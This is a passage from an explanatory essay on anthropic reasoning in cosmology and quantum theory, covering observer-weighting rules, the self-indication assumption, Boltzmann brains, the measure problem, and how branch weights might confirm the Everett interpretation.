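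Hartle and Srednicki have moved much closer to Page since their 2007 paper, in which they counted only the existence of our data. They now agree that first-person probabilities for a complete list of exclusive outcomes sum to one, and that the quantum state of the universe doesn't determine them. They also think that giving equal weight to all observers is equivalent to one of Page's proposed rules. Page makes the weights part of the theory, while Hartle and Srednicki keep the two separate, though they concede that this difference is partly a matter of wording. The real disagreement is about which weights are acceptable. Hartle and Srednicki refuse to assign a prior probability of one to any assumption about who we are, and they allow the assumption that we are atypical. They also deny that a large universe requires any change to the Born rule, which quantum theory uses to calculate probabilities.

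The philosopher Simon Friederich argues in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* that observations can't test xerographic distributions. Suppose you are one of 100 prisoners, 90 of them in blue cells and ten in red ones, and you learn that your cell is blue. On Srednicki and Hartle's method you would still have some confidence in the uniform distribution, which gives you a 10 per cent probability of being in a red cell. Friederich finds this incoherent, and would change the distribution to 1/90 for each blue cell. The incoherence seems avoidable, because you can also keep believing that a die is fair after throwing a six, although that hypothesis gave the other faces a combined probability of 5/6. His other reason is harder to answer. Tosses can reveal a coin's actual bias, but nothing in the world corresponds to the true probability of being one prisoner and not another.

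### Shares of observers' time

Dorr and Arntzenius propose a rule called PROPORTION, which fixes the weights whenever the total time lived by observers is finite. Under this rule, your prior probability, before any evidence, of having a certain property given some hypothesis about the world should equal the share of all observers' time that you would expect observers with that property to take up if the hypothesis were true. The rule counts time rather than observers because you may be unsure when it is as well as who you are. Someone who lives for 80 years counts as much as 80 creatures that live for a year each.

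For the prisoners, who all live equally long, the rule assigns a probability of 0.9 to being in a blue cell. Bostrom defends this number with a bet. If all 100 prisoners paid 95 cents for a ticket that returned $1 to those in blue cells, they would pay $95 in total and get back $90. If they all sold such tickets for 85 cents, they would collect $85 and owe $90. The only price at which nobody can make a sure profit from them as a group is 90 cents.

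The rule is more controversial when chance decides how many observers there are. In an example from Bostrom, a dungeon has 100 numbered cells and a machine called the incubator. The machine creates one person in cell 1, then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person in each of the other 99 cells, and if it lands tails, the machine stops. You wake in a cell knowing all this, and then discover that you are in cell 1.

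On heads, a hundredth of all observers' time passes in cell 1, and on tails all of it does. Before you see the number, your probability of heads is 1/2. Afterwards it is

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/101

You should therefore be 99 per cent sure that a fair coin landed tails. Many people would rather say 1/2. One way to get that answer is to keep the probability at 1/2 before and after seeing the number. Dorr and Arntzenius find this hard to take seriously, because you were certain to be in cell 1 if the coin landed tails and unlikely to be there if it landed heads. The alternative is to be confident of heads before seeing the number, so that seeing it lowers your confidence to 1/2.

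### Whether more observers make a theory more probable

The self-indication assumption provides that initial confidence by multiplying each theory's prior by the number of observers the theory contains. In the dungeon, the odds on heads start at 100 to 1, and discovering that you are in cell 1 divides them by 100.

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) defends the assumption with a similar case. God tosses a fair coin and creates people in numbered rooms, ten if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under PROPORTION, the probability of heads is 0.99. Olum gives it 1/2, because there are ten ways for you to be in such a room on heads and ten on tails.

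To decide between these answers, Olum replaces God with an experimenter who takes subjects from a large pool of people. If the experimenter draws everyone at random, you are 100 times as likely to take part on tails. You should then be 99 per cent sure of tails before you see your room number, and consider heads and tails equally likely if it is ten or less. If the experimenter had promised to include you however the coin landed, you would learn nothing from taking part, and a low room number would make heads 99 per cent probable. But the experimenter can't promise places to 1,000 people when only ten may be needed. Everyone God creates is in the same position and can reason the same way, so Olum concludes that their case resembles the random draw.

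Rejecting the self-indication assumption also has strange results. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces a smaller number, which you know. Under the assumption, the probability of heads falls smoothly to zero as that number does. Without it, the probability stays at 1/2 even if heads produces a single person, but drops to zero if heads produces nobody.

Olum also adapts an example of Bostrom's in which a plan seems to affect whether a star explodes. A nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding, and humanity resolves to colonise space if it does. If colonisation would multiply the number of people who ever live by 1,000, we are 1,000 times less likely to be among the earliest people if the star explodes. Taking our early position into account therefore reduces the probability of an explosion from 0.9 to less than 0.01, even if the star's fate is already settled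 and the light hasn't reached us. Under the self-indication assumption, the larger population also multiplies the odds of an explosion by 1,000, which cancels the reduction and leaves the probability at 0.9. The same cancellation removes the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in history that humanity will probably die out soon.

In the random draw, taking part is ordinary evidence with an ordinary likelihood. From a pool of 100,000 people, you have a probability of 0.0001 of taking part on heads and 0.01 on tails. An experiment with a million subjects could not draw from this pool, because the likelihood of taking part would have to be ten. Dorr and Arntzenius show that the problem is general. If the likelihood of "I am an observer" rises in proportion to the number of observers, it exceeds one when there are enough of them, which is impossible for a probability.

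A genuine likelihood instead levels off as the number of regions grows. In *The Observer Strikes Back*, Hartle and Hertog (2015) divide the universe into regions as large as the part we can see, each with the same small probability of containing observers like us. Suppose one theory predicts 1,000 regions and another predicts ten. If the probability for each region is one in a million, the existence of at least one such observer favours the larger universe by almost 100 to 1. At one in a hundred the factor is 10.5, and at 0.9 it is almost exactly one, because both universes are then almost certain to contain such an observer. The self-indication assumption would give a factor of 100 in all three cases.

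Its supporters therefore have to build the preference for many observers into the prior. In the dungeon, heads would have a prior of 100/101, although everyone knows that the coin is fair. This violates the widely accepted principle that if all you know about an event is its chance, your probability for it should equal that chance. The adjusted priors must also sum to one, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose infinitely many theories, with 2, 4, 8 and so on observers, have priors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Multiplying each prior by the number of observers gives one every time, so the total is infinite and dividing by it can't make the adjusted priors sum to one.

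The best-known objection to the assumption is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher, which *Is Many Likelier than Few?* treats as the best test of ideas in this area. Physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to run it, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times as probable. If they ran the experiment and the result favoured the theory with fewer observers by a billion to one, the philosopher would still favour the other theory by 1,000 to 1. Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion, while Bostrom takes it as a reason to reject the assumption.

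The astronomer Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, finds reasoning presumptuous both with and without the self-indication assumption. With it, we would have to begin at least 10²⁰ times as confident that humanity will fill the galaxy as that it will die out by 2100, and would reach even odds only after learning the date. Without it, the Bayes factor against some populous futures can exceed 10⁴⁰. If astronomers then discovered a civilisation spanning a galaxy, we would have to conclude that they had faked the data, even if we had put the chance of a hoax at one in a billion. Lacki attributes this penalty to the same effect that lowers a flexible model's score, since a theory with more people whom we might have been assigns each of them a smaller share of the probability.

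The choice of how to divide the unit of probability arises even within one theory. Page (2010), in *Agnesi Weighting for the Measure Problem of Cosmology*, considers a quantum state that combines two universes, in which the only observations are of loons and bears. Suppose the two universes have equal weight. The smaller contains nine observations of a loon and one of a bear, and the larger contains 100 of a loon and 900 of a bear. Averaging the fractions of loon observations in the two universes, 0.9 and 0.1, gives a loon a probability of 0.5. Dividing the expected number of loon observations, 54.5, by the expected number of all observations, 505, gives 0.11.

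Averaging the fractions agrees with PROPORTION. Dividing the expected numbers favours the larger universe, as the self-indication assumption does. The probabilities of a loon and a bear sum to one under both methods. Page sees no clear reason to prefer either method, unless quantum measurements have only one outcome, which would favour averaging the fractions.

### Who counts as an observer

According to Lacki, there is no consensus on which observers belong in the reference class, and suggestions range from all sentient beings to people exactly like you.

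Olum gives an example in which the probability of heads depends on the choice of reference class. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten humans on heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. Without the self-indication assumption, the probability of heads is 0.99 if chimpanzees belong to the reference class and 1/2 if they don't. To choose between these answers, you would need to settle what chimpanzees can understand, even though you already know that you aren't one. With the assumption, the probability is 1/2 in either case, because including the chimpanzees raises the prior odds of tails and makes your observation less likely on tails by the same factor.

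The question mostly disappears for new evidence. Dorr and Arntzenius derive from PROPORTION a rule for updating that considers only people who have the evidence you already had. To compare two theories, you find the share of those people's total time that belongs to people who also have the new evidence, under each theory. The ratio of the two shares is the Bayes factor. Someone who measures a physical constant can therefore ignore lizards and chimpanzees. The rule doesn't help with facts we have always known, such as that we are human, because we never had a body of evidence that didn't include them.

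Friederich proposes a class of exactly those observers you could be, given your background information. It is wider than Garriga and Vilenkin's class, which contains only observers with the same information as you. The prisoners all have different memories, but until they learn the colours of their cells, each could be in any cell, so all 100 belong to Friederich's class.

The proposal leaves the odds unchanged in the case of the beings on Jupiter. Our background information includes the fact that we are human, so none of us could be a jovian, and a theory is not penalized for including jovians. Friederich considers setting that fact aside, but then we would also have to decide whether to set aside results from particle accelerators, since humans built them. We would then know so little that we could hardly assign the theories sensible priors.

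This protects the jovians just as the last row of the red-blue table protected the ten-red theory. If the background information includes the fact we want to use as a test, every theory gives that fact a probability of one. Friederich recognises this problem in the case of the cosmological constant, which sets how strongly empty space drives the universe's expansion. In some theories it varies from region to region, and to test them against the value we measured, we must include observers who find other values. Friederich doubts there is a single best way to decide what to leave out of the background information. He asks only that we be able to count the observers who remain and defend our priors for the theories given the reduced information. In practice, cosmologists count something easier, such as the matter in giant galaxies, and their predictions vary greatly with what they count.

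### Boltzmann brains

After the stars have burned out and the black holes have evaporated, accelerating expansion will keep empty space slightly above absolute zero. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) explains that fluctuations will then occasionally assemble a Boltzmann brain, a short-lived brain that may have somebody's memories. About 120 billion humans have lived so far, and Boltzmann brains will vastly outnumber us if the universe lasts long enough.

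Page answers that the disordered experiences of Boltzmann brains dilute the probability of orderly ones like ours, as the example with 100,010 occurrences illustrated. He points out that the theory's likelihood already includes the possibilities that we are ordinary observers or are among the few Boltzmann brains with orderly experiences. Together these make up only a tiny fraction of the total, so neither helps the theory. He compares the problem to a prediction of nineteenth-century physics that a hot body in equilibrium should radiate infinite power. Physicists took that prediction as a sign that the theory was wrong.

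Dorr and Arntzenius reach a similar result from PROPORTION. They add that a theory without Boltzmann brains may deserve a lower prior if it needs a special mechanism to prevent them. But the more brains the rival theory predicts, the harder it is for a difference in priors to outweigh the evidence. The reference class matters little, because even if only creatures with bodies count, or only those that live long enough to think properly, fluctuations eventually produce far more of them than evolution did.

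Srednicki and Hartle instead ask which of the copies of our data we are. In their example, a universe begins with a Big Bang and expands forever, so infinitely many Boltzmann brains form, and a tiny fraction of them have exactly our data. If we are typical of all the copies, we are almost certainly one of these brains, our next observation will almost certainly be disordered, and we can't make any reliable predictions. Srednicki and Hartle therefore assume that we are atypical, by giving weight only to copies close enough to the Big Bang to be ordinary observers. They answer "we do not know" to the question of how we know that we aren't Boltzmann brains. But their assumption predicts that the world will remain orderly, and each orderly observation supports it.

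They still treat us as typical in some cases, such as when many laboratories measure the same constant, because nothing about our laboratory's situation distinguishes it from the rest. Ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains, by contrast, live at very different times. The drawback of their solution is that a theory full of Boltzmann brains, combined with the assumption that we aren't among them, can predict what we see as well as a theory without any. Observations of order then can't help us choose between the two theories, so the choice depends on their priors alone.

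Ebtekar and colleagues go further, arguing that the number of Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a cosmology. In their view, the problem comes from reasoning without preferring some hypotheses to others. Suppose we know the laws of physics but spread our probability as evenly as possible over the universe's possible states. Nearly all of these states resemble heat death, the final state in which no useful order remains, so we should expect our surroundings to dissolve at once, even if the universe contains no Boltzmann brains. If we knew we had a gigabyte of mostly blank memory, we could record some measurements, but our beliefs would never get more than a gigabyte away from heat death, which is far too little to assure us of any large-scale order.

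Ebtekar and colleagues' remedy is Solomonoff's preference for short programs. A program that continues an orderly past in an orderly way is usually shorter than one that ends the order, so an observer with this preference expects the order to continue. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result from Hutter and the physicist Markus Müller that this is true even of observers who know their universe is full of Boltzmann brains.

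McQueen and Müller debate this result in *Realism about the external world* (2026). Müller argues that you are a pattern of information that both an ordinary observer and a Boltzmann brain contain, so asking which of them you are makes no more sense than asking whether the number five is the fingers of your left hand or your right. In his view, what you experience next depends on how simply the pattern can continue, and "business as usual" is simpler than sudden disintegration, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

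McQueen objects that the pattern must contain more than conscious experience, since it has to make waking up probable even for someone in a dreamless sleep. In Müller's own earlier example, the nervous system of an insect near the edge of a table may carry signs of the edge that make a fall predictable, even if the insect is unaware of them. A Boltzmann brain could likewise carry signs of the chaos around it, and disintegration would then be the simple continuation. McQueen thinks it would be ad hoc to define the pattern to exclude those signs.

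Müller derives probabilities from simplicity instead of counting, so the dispute is over how to weight observations, not whether to normalise the weights. Weighting by simplicity could also keep many Boltzmann brains from lowering a theory's likelihood. As with Hutter's count of the digits needed to locate an observer, specifying the era just after the Big Bang takes much less information than specifying one fluctuation in an endless future.

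Cosmologists still use the count to test models. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) requires ordinary observers to outnumber Boltzmann brains in a universe that repeats itself. It estimates that a history like ours contains between 10¹¹ and 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers, a range so wide that only the enormous time scales could make it unimportant. A repeating period of about e to the power 10¹²² is much too long to meet the requirement.

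### Counting in an infinite universe

When the number of observers is infinite, there may be no fraction to calculate. Dorr and Arntzenius imagine an endless plain of black and white houses in a chessboard pattern, with one person born in each. If you haven't yet been outside, the natural probability that your house is black is 1/2. As we draw larger circles on the plain, the fraction of black houses inside them approaches 1/2. But we could also list the houses by repeatedly taking one black house and then two white ones. Neither colour ever runs out, so every house has a place on the list, yet the fraction of black houses approaches 1/3 as we go down it. With other lists, the fraction can approach any number between 0 and 1.

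Dorr and Arntzenius conclude that the order matters, even though the people are the same in every order. If it didn't, the probability of a black house would have to be 1/2, 1/3 and every other fraction at once, unless infinite universes had a prior of zero. They favour the circles because they are simple, whereas a list that gives 1/3 has to make ever longer jumps across the plain.

Simplicity doesn't always determine a single answer. Suppose an endless road is divided by a wall, with houses 100 metres apart to the west and 10 kilometres apart to the east. If we count the houses inside an expanding circle centred on the wall, we find 100 western houses for every eastern one, so your probability of living in the west is 100/101. If we instead add one house on each side at every step, it is 1/2. Dorr and Arntzenius would average the probabilities given by the simple methods, with more weight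 on the simpler ones. Equal weights would give about 0.75 here.

In Einstein's theory of relativity, we can't even count using the circles, because their closest equivalents in spacetime generally contain infinitely many observers. Cosmologists call the search for a rule the measure problem. It is most pressing for eternal inflation, in which space keeps expanding and new regions form within it forever.

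One rule is to count all observations up to some late time, find the fraction of each kind, and then let that time increase without limit. In a universe whose volume grows exponentially, nearly all the observations counted come from close to the end, when almost all observers are Boltzmann brains. Page first proposed to count observations per unit of volume, so that the growth of space wouldn't give later times more weight. Boltzmann brains are so thinly spread that any one moment in the far future would count for very little under this rule. But there are infinitely many such moments, and together they still outweigh the limited period in which ordinary observers live.

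Page therefore also multiplies the contribution of each moment by

1 / (1 + t²)

where t is the time since the Big Bang in Planck units, each about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. The graph of this formula is a curve called the witch of Agnesi, after the mathematician Maria Gaetana Agnesi. The area under it is finite, so even an endless future makes a finite contribution. A moment ten times as late counts for a hundredth as much. If Boltzmann brains formed at a constant density from now on, their whole future would count no more than if they formed at that density for one further lifetime of the universe, with every moment weighted like the present.

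Page chose this formula because it was the simplest he could think of that gave a finite total. A steeper one, with t⁴ in place of t², would also give a finite total but different probabilities. A rival method stops counting wherever space has expanded by a fixed, very large factor. The choice of factor hardly affects the results, but the method prevents Boltzmann brains from dominating only if they form slowly enough in every kind of region where observers can live. Page thinks this condition is hard to meet if there are very many kinds of region.

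A solution to the measure problem would give physicists the fraction of observers who see each result. Srednicki and Hartle point out that we would still need a xerographic distribution to say which of those observers we might be. According to Janssen, the measure problem was still unsolved in June 2026, so the likelihood of a theory with an infinite universe depends on a method of counting that physicists haven't agreed on.

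## Quantum theory in which every outcome happens

Quantum theory describes a system by its quantum state, which is often a sum of components, one for each possible result of a measurement. A number called an amplitude multiplies each component. The Born rule gives each result a probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size. If a particle's spin has an amplitude of 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down, the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. In a one-world version of the theory, only one of these results happens. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett III proposed that both happen. The state changes over time according to a deterministic law, the Schrödinger equation, which Everett applied to instruments and observers as well as to particles.

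In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, Wallace (2026) describes an observer looking at a cat whose state is a sum of a living cat and a dead one. If the cat were simply alive, the observer would see it alive, and likewise if it were dead. The Schrödinger equation acts on each component separately, so looking at the sum produces a sum of a living cat with an observer who sees it alive and a dead cat with an observer who sees it dead. Interactions with the surroundings soon stop the two components from affecting each other, and each then develops like an ordinary world, which Everettians call a branch. Every result with a non-zero amplitude occurs in some branch, and the square of the amplitude's size is the branch's weight.

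### Ten spin measurements

Suppose a physicist measures the spins of ten particles, each with a probability of one half of being up. One-world quantum theory gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences of results a probability of 1/1024. On Everett's theory, every sequence certainly occurs in some branch. If the evidence is only that the observed sequence occurs in some branch, Everett's theory has a likelihood of one, and the evidence favours it by 1,024 to 1, whichever sequence the physicist sees. Another ten measurements would raise the ratio to more than a million to one.

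Hilary Greaves (2007), in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, calls this way of updating naive conditionalisation and treats its result as a reductio ad absurdum. Bradley (2010), in *Confirmation in a Branching World*, adds that ancient people could have had overwhelming evidence for many worlds just by thinking of the possibility and watching the weather. The likelihoods of the 1,024 sequences add up to 1,024, as they did for the model that fitted a separate bias to each coin toss.

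A low prior would only delay the problem, as it did with the all-predicting theory. The philosopher Alastair Wilson points out in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* (2014) that because branching happens so often, the prior would have to be arbitrarily low, which amounts to ruling the theory out before looking at any evidence.

Naive conditionalisation also makes it impossible to test one branching theory against another. A theory that assigns spin up a weight of 0.9 and a theory that assigns it 0.5 both entail that every sequence occurs, so a thousand measurements can't favour one over the other. Greaves stresses that this problem also affects people who doubt Everett's theory, because anyone who gives a branching theory some probability needs a rule for updating that probability.

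### Updating on branch weights

A one-world theory would be just as hard to test if it listed the possible results without giving their chances. Greaves proposes that we can use branch weights to test Everett's theory as we use chances to test a one-world theory. Before the measurement, we multiply each one-world theory's prior by the chance it gives each possible result, and each branching theory's prior by the weight it gives that result. After the measurement, we keep the products for the result we saw and rescale them to add up to one.

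Suppose quantum theory gives spin up a probability of 0.9, and a rival one-world theory gives it 0.5. The table compares the two ways of updating.

| | Prior | Up, using weights | Up, naive | Down, using weights | Down, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-world quantum theory | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Everett's theory | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Rival theory | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

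Under naive conditionalisation, a down result raises the probability of Everett's theory from 0.10 to 0.26, although quantum theory makes that result improbable. With weights, the same result lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.03. One-world quantum theory also stays four times as probable as Everett's theory, which is reasonable because the two make the same predictions.

As with the all-predicting theory, someone who updates naively would sell a bet on Everett's theory before the measurement and buy it back at a higher price afterwards, whatever the result. If the world branches, they lose money in both branches.

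Greaves defends branch weights by starting from decisions. David Deutsch and Wallace had argued that a rational person who believed Everett's theory would use the weights as if they were probabilities. If a disaster had to happen in either the up branch or the down branch, such a person would choose the branch with less weight. Greaves calls the weights a "caring measure" because they measure how much to care about each of one's future selves.

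Greaves then extends this to beliefs. An experimenter deciding in advance what to believe after seeing spin up must plan the same response for a single world where the spin is up and for an up branch, because the two situations look exactly alike. Greaves argues that the usual reasons for updating on chances therefore support updating on weights too. The argument depends on weights guiding decisions as chances do, and Greaves admits that if they can't, the Everett interpretation is "sunk". Greaves and Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, develop a general account that doesn't assume any branching theory is true, in which the frequencies observed in repeated experiments can confirm a branching theory just as they confirm a probabilistic one.

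Branch weights obey the normalisation principle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared sizes of the amplitudes add up to the square of the quantum state's length. That length is one, and the Schrödinger equation never changes it. When a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one. After ten measurements, each with two equally weighted outcomes, each of the 1,024 possible sequences therefore has a weight of 1/1,024. The Bayes factor between Everett's theory and one-world quantum theory is then one, whichever sequence appears.

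Weights also let us compare branching theories. If spin up has a weight of 0.9 in each measurement, ten ups in a row have a weight of about 0.35. If up and down have equal weights, ten ups have a weight of 1/1024. Seeing ten ups therefore favours the 0.9 theory by about 357 to 1.

But numbers that add up to one need not be probabilities. Greaves gives the example of areas on a desktop, which obey the same axioms, although nobody needs to know the "probability" of an inkblot that is certainly there. Assigning one half each to up and down would also give a total of one, but the predictions would be wrong when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Everettians can't find the right numbers by counting branches either. Wallace explains that 100 branches can become 10,000 if we describe the same events on a finer scale, and that there isn't even an approximate fact about how many there are.

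### Which branch we are in

Bradley keeps the ordinary rule for updating but changes what counts as the evidence. After a measurement, observers who haven't yet looked at the result don't know which branch they are in. When they look, they learn a self-locating proposition, "the spin is up in this branch". Its probability depends on how they came to be observing that branch rather than the other.

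Bradley compares this to drawing a ball from an urn. If a fair coin lands tails, the urn contains one large ball and one small one. If it lands heads, the urn contains a single ball, and a second toss decides its size. Someone shakes the urn until a ball comes out through a hole, and the ball is small. If the hole is too narrow for large balls, the probability of getting a small ball was 1 on tails and 1/2 on heads, so the result favours tails by 2 to 1. If balls of both sizes come out equally easily, the probability was 1/2 in both cases, so the result favours neither heads nor tails.

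Tails corresponds to Everett's theory, with its two branches, and heads to the one-world theory. For every result to favour Everett's theory, the hole would have to let out only small balls whenever a small ball appeared and only large balls whenever a large one did, which no hole can do. If observers could find themselves only in up branches when the world branches, seeing spin up would favour Everett's theory, but seeing spin down would refute it. Bradley concludes that when the branches have equal weight, we should treat the selection as random, in which case neither result favours either theory.

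Wilson accepts this conclusion but finds a gap in the argument. A selection that isn't completely biased in both directions need not be random. If it put the observer in the up branch 99 per cent of the time, spin up would favour Everett's theory by almost 2 to 1. Bradley apparently fills the gap with a principle from the philosopher Adam Elga, that people who can't tell two situations in the same world apart should consider them equally probable. Wilson warns Everettians against this principle because it would assign equal probabilities to up and down even when their weights were 0.9 and 0.1. Wilson instead argues from symmetry that if the weights are equal, nothing could make one branch more probable than the other. This repairs the argument for equal weights, but Everettians need another argument for unequal ones.

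Everett's theory might also become more probable before anyone looks at the result, just because it predicts more observers. The self-indication assumption would have this effect, and reasoning from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle might too. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, erasing her memory of Monday's waking in between. Many philosophers think that Beauty, on waking, should give heads a probability of 1/3. If an extra waking counts in favour of tails, an extra observer might count in favour of Everett's theory.

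Bradley avoids this by arguing that Beauty's answer should be 1/2. Wilson thinks 1/3 is right for Beauty but says the cases differ. The experimenters could toss the coin as late as Monday night without changing their plan. If it is Monday, heads has a chance of 1/2, but if it is Tuesday, the coin must have landed tails. Beauty no longer knows which day it is, so she must give heads a probability below 1/2. But no coin toss decides whether Everett's theory is true, and a physicist who has made a measurement but not looked at the result has lost no information relevant to that question.

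### Why weights should guide belief

In *Probability in the Everett World* (2006), the philosopher Huw Price asks what would be wrong with using different weights. Suppose the Born rule gives up and down weights of one half each, but Price's character Heretic calculates from a different quantum state and uses 1/3 and 2/3. These also add up to one, so a bookmaker can't exploit Heretic. In a one-world theory, we could test Heretic's weights against the observed frequencies. But in Everett's theory, every possible frequency occurs in some branch, and we can't say that most branches agree with the Born rule because there is no definite number of branches.

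Greaves would say that we can learn from experiments which weights are right. Price replies that this is circular, because Greaves justifies using weights to learn from experiments by their use in decisions, and that use is what Heretic disputes.

Price also defends naive conditionalisation by appealing to the rule that we should use all our evidence. Someone who accepts Everett's theory and sees heads on a quantum coin-tosser infers that another branch contains tails. They would have expected both branches whatever weights they believed in, so they could not learn the weights from any amount of such data.

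In Price's version of Sleeping Beauty, a coin toss assigns Beauty to one of two groups. The experimenters wake each person in the first group on one random day out of five, and each person in the second group on all five days, with no memory of earlier wakings. Beauty wakes and learns that it is Thursday. Waking on Thursday was certain in the second group but had a probability of 1/5 in the first, so it seems to favour the second group by 5 to 1.

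Price then imagines that everyone wakes only once, but that in one group a quantum measurement with five equally weighted results determines the day. On Everett's theory, each person in that group splits into five, one for each day. Someone who wakes on Thursday and reasons as Beauty did gives odds of 5 to 1 that they are in the group that branched. Price asks what is wrong with this reasoning. Someone who updates on weights can answer that the five branches share the weight of one ordinary waking, so Thursday has a probability of 1/5 in either group. But Price asks what justifies dividing that weight when all five wakings are as real as Beauty's.

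Price provisionally concludes that naive conditionalisation is correct and that its absurd result counts against Everett's theory. On this view, a theory gains no advantage from being confirmed by every observation, and the confirmation doesn't help to find the weights. But people who update naively lose money in every branch, which is a difficulty for Price. Price accepts that a foreseeable loss in every branch would be a defect even in Everett's world, but has some doubt about whether betting arguments work there at all.

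### Observers with misleading records

In *One world versus many*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2013) imagines a multiverse with no branch weights. Its inhabitants have a machine with a button. Pressing the button replaces their universe with two successors, and the machine writes a 0 on a tape in one successor and a 1 in the other. The inhabitants know that their universe splits, but they wrongly believe that a law assigns weights to the two results, and they try to discover these weights by Greaves and Myrvold's method.

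After ten presses there are 1,024 branches. In the 252 branches whose tapes have five zeros, the inhabitants estimate that a 0 has a weight of about one half. In the ten branches whose tapes have nine zeros, the estimate is much higher. After many more presses, the inhabitants of every branch are almost certain that the weights match the frequencies on their own tape, although there are no weights. They know that other branches have different tapes, but they estimate that those branches have so little weight that they hardly matter.

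In Everett's world, too, some observers will see convincing evidence against the Born rule. Everettians can reply that such observers have little weight. If up and down have equal weights, for example, the branches with at least nine ups in ten measurements have a combined weight of about one per cent. Kent's example shows why this reply isn't enough by itself, because the inhabitants of the weightless multiverse dismiss one another in the same way. Kent adds that a multiverse could even have numbers written in the sky of each branch that add up to one but mean nothing.

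Two more of Kent's examples challenge Greaves's step from decisions to beliefs. In one multiverse, each press creates three copies of the universe with a 0 and one with a 1. After many presses, nearly all the copies have tapes with about 75 per cent zeros, so inhabitants who rely on their tapes usually reach a sensible weight of 3/4. In another, each press creates one copy of each kind, but people in the copy with a 0 feel pleasure and pain three times as intensely. Someone deciding which successors to help also has a reason to give that copy a weight of 3/4. But nearly all the tapes now have about 50 per cent zeros, so a weight that is right for caring about people can be wrong for predicting what they will see.

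Kent also denies that a rational person must care about future selves in proportion to their weights. One person might care mostly about the worst-off future self, and another might want the best possible future self to exist somewhere. Both policies are coherent, although they break the rules of rationality that Greaves and Myrvold propose.

Defenders of many worlds sometimes reply that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of probability in a single world either. Kent proposes a one-world account that doesn't carry over to many worlds. In one world, a theory that a coin is fair can mean that no description of the results is much shorter than the list of results. If 99 per cent of a very long series were heads, we could compress the record to about 8 per cent of its length, and the theory would be false. In Everett's theory, records that can be compressed like this and records that can't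 both exist, so neither kind could refute the theory in this way.

### Whether any result could confirm the theory

Adlam (2015) argues in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* that no measurement could support Everett's theory over another theory that allows the same result. If Everett's theory is true, we learn only which branch we are in when we see a result. Adlam also assumes that learning only where we are should never change our beliefs about the world as a whole. It follows that no result gives us a reason to raise the probability of Everett's theory.

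To support the claim about what we learn, Adlam describes a person who is about to be duplicated, with the two copies ending up in different places. When one copy finds out where it is, it learns nothing new about the world, unless a non-physical self has gone into that copy and not the other. Adlam supports the other premise by pointing out that rules which let self-locating evidence change our beliefs about the world tend to favour theories with many duplicates of our brains. If the number of duplicates keeps growing, we could become certain of such a theory however improbable it seemed at first.

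Adlam thinks Greaves's rule has the same flaw. In ordinary branching, though, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one, so a theory doesn't gain probability by having more branches. Adlam's premise about self-locating evidence is also too strong. If it were true, nobody in a very large universe could measure a physical constant, which was also the problem with counting only the existence of our data. A defender of Adlam could answer that in a finite universe we can count how many people with our memories get each reading, whereas Everettians have only the weights.

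### The dispute in 2026

Wallace's 2026 defence of many worlds starts from the success of quantum theory. The known one-world alternatives, such as pilot-wave theory and theories in which the quantum state randomly collapses, reproduce its predictions for slow-moving particles without electromagnetic radiation. But no satisfactory version of these alternatives reproduces the predictions of quantum field theory, on which most modern physics depends. Wallace concludes that we should take Everett's theory seriously and revise our philosophy to fit it, as physicists did with relativity. On this view, objective probabilities are branch weights, or at least depend on them, and rival accounts of probability are no clearer.

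Much of the success Wallace appeals to consists of frequencies that match the Born rule, so his argument supports Everett's theory only if branch weights can serve as likelihoods. He doesn't count the theory's prediction of every result as a success.

Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that Everettians can't obtain the Born rule as an axiom, by deduction, or by induction from past results. An axiom can't assign probabilities to branches because, in the modern version of the theory, branches emerge from the quantum state. Tables emerge from chemistry in the same way, and nobody can add an axiom to chemistry that makes all tables yellow.

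Adlam and Barandes argue that probabilities can't be deduced from premises that contain none. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, that fraction isn't a probability until someone picks a marble. In Everett's theory, nothing picks a branch. Symmetry doesn't help for the same reason. We can't use a dartboard's symmetry to predict where darts will land unless we know something about how people throw them, and Everett's theory has nothing that corresponds to the throw.

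They also reject arguments from betting. In some branches, a freak event stops a bookmaker who should have won from collecting, so a person with incoherent prices doesn't lose in every branch. Everettians can't dismiss these branches as improbable until they have shown that low weight means low probability. This objection also weakens the betting argument against naive conditionalisation.

The Born rule has worked so far, but on Everett's theory every possible continuation of our past will occur in some branch. Adlam and Barandes argue that our past results therefore give us no reason to expect one continuation over another unless we already treat the weights as probabilities.

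Hartle and Srednicki made a similar complaint about large universes, and Everettians can use Page's answer to it. An observer who hasn't yet looked at the result can calculate as if something had selected their branch. Adlam and Barandes expect their argument to apply also to cosmological multiverses and most other uses of self-locating probabilities, so accepting it would mean giving up much more than many worlds.

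Even if they are right, naive conditionalisation doesn't follow. Without first-person probabilities, Everett's theory doesn't assign our observation any likelihood, including a likelihood of one.

### Rare life and many histories

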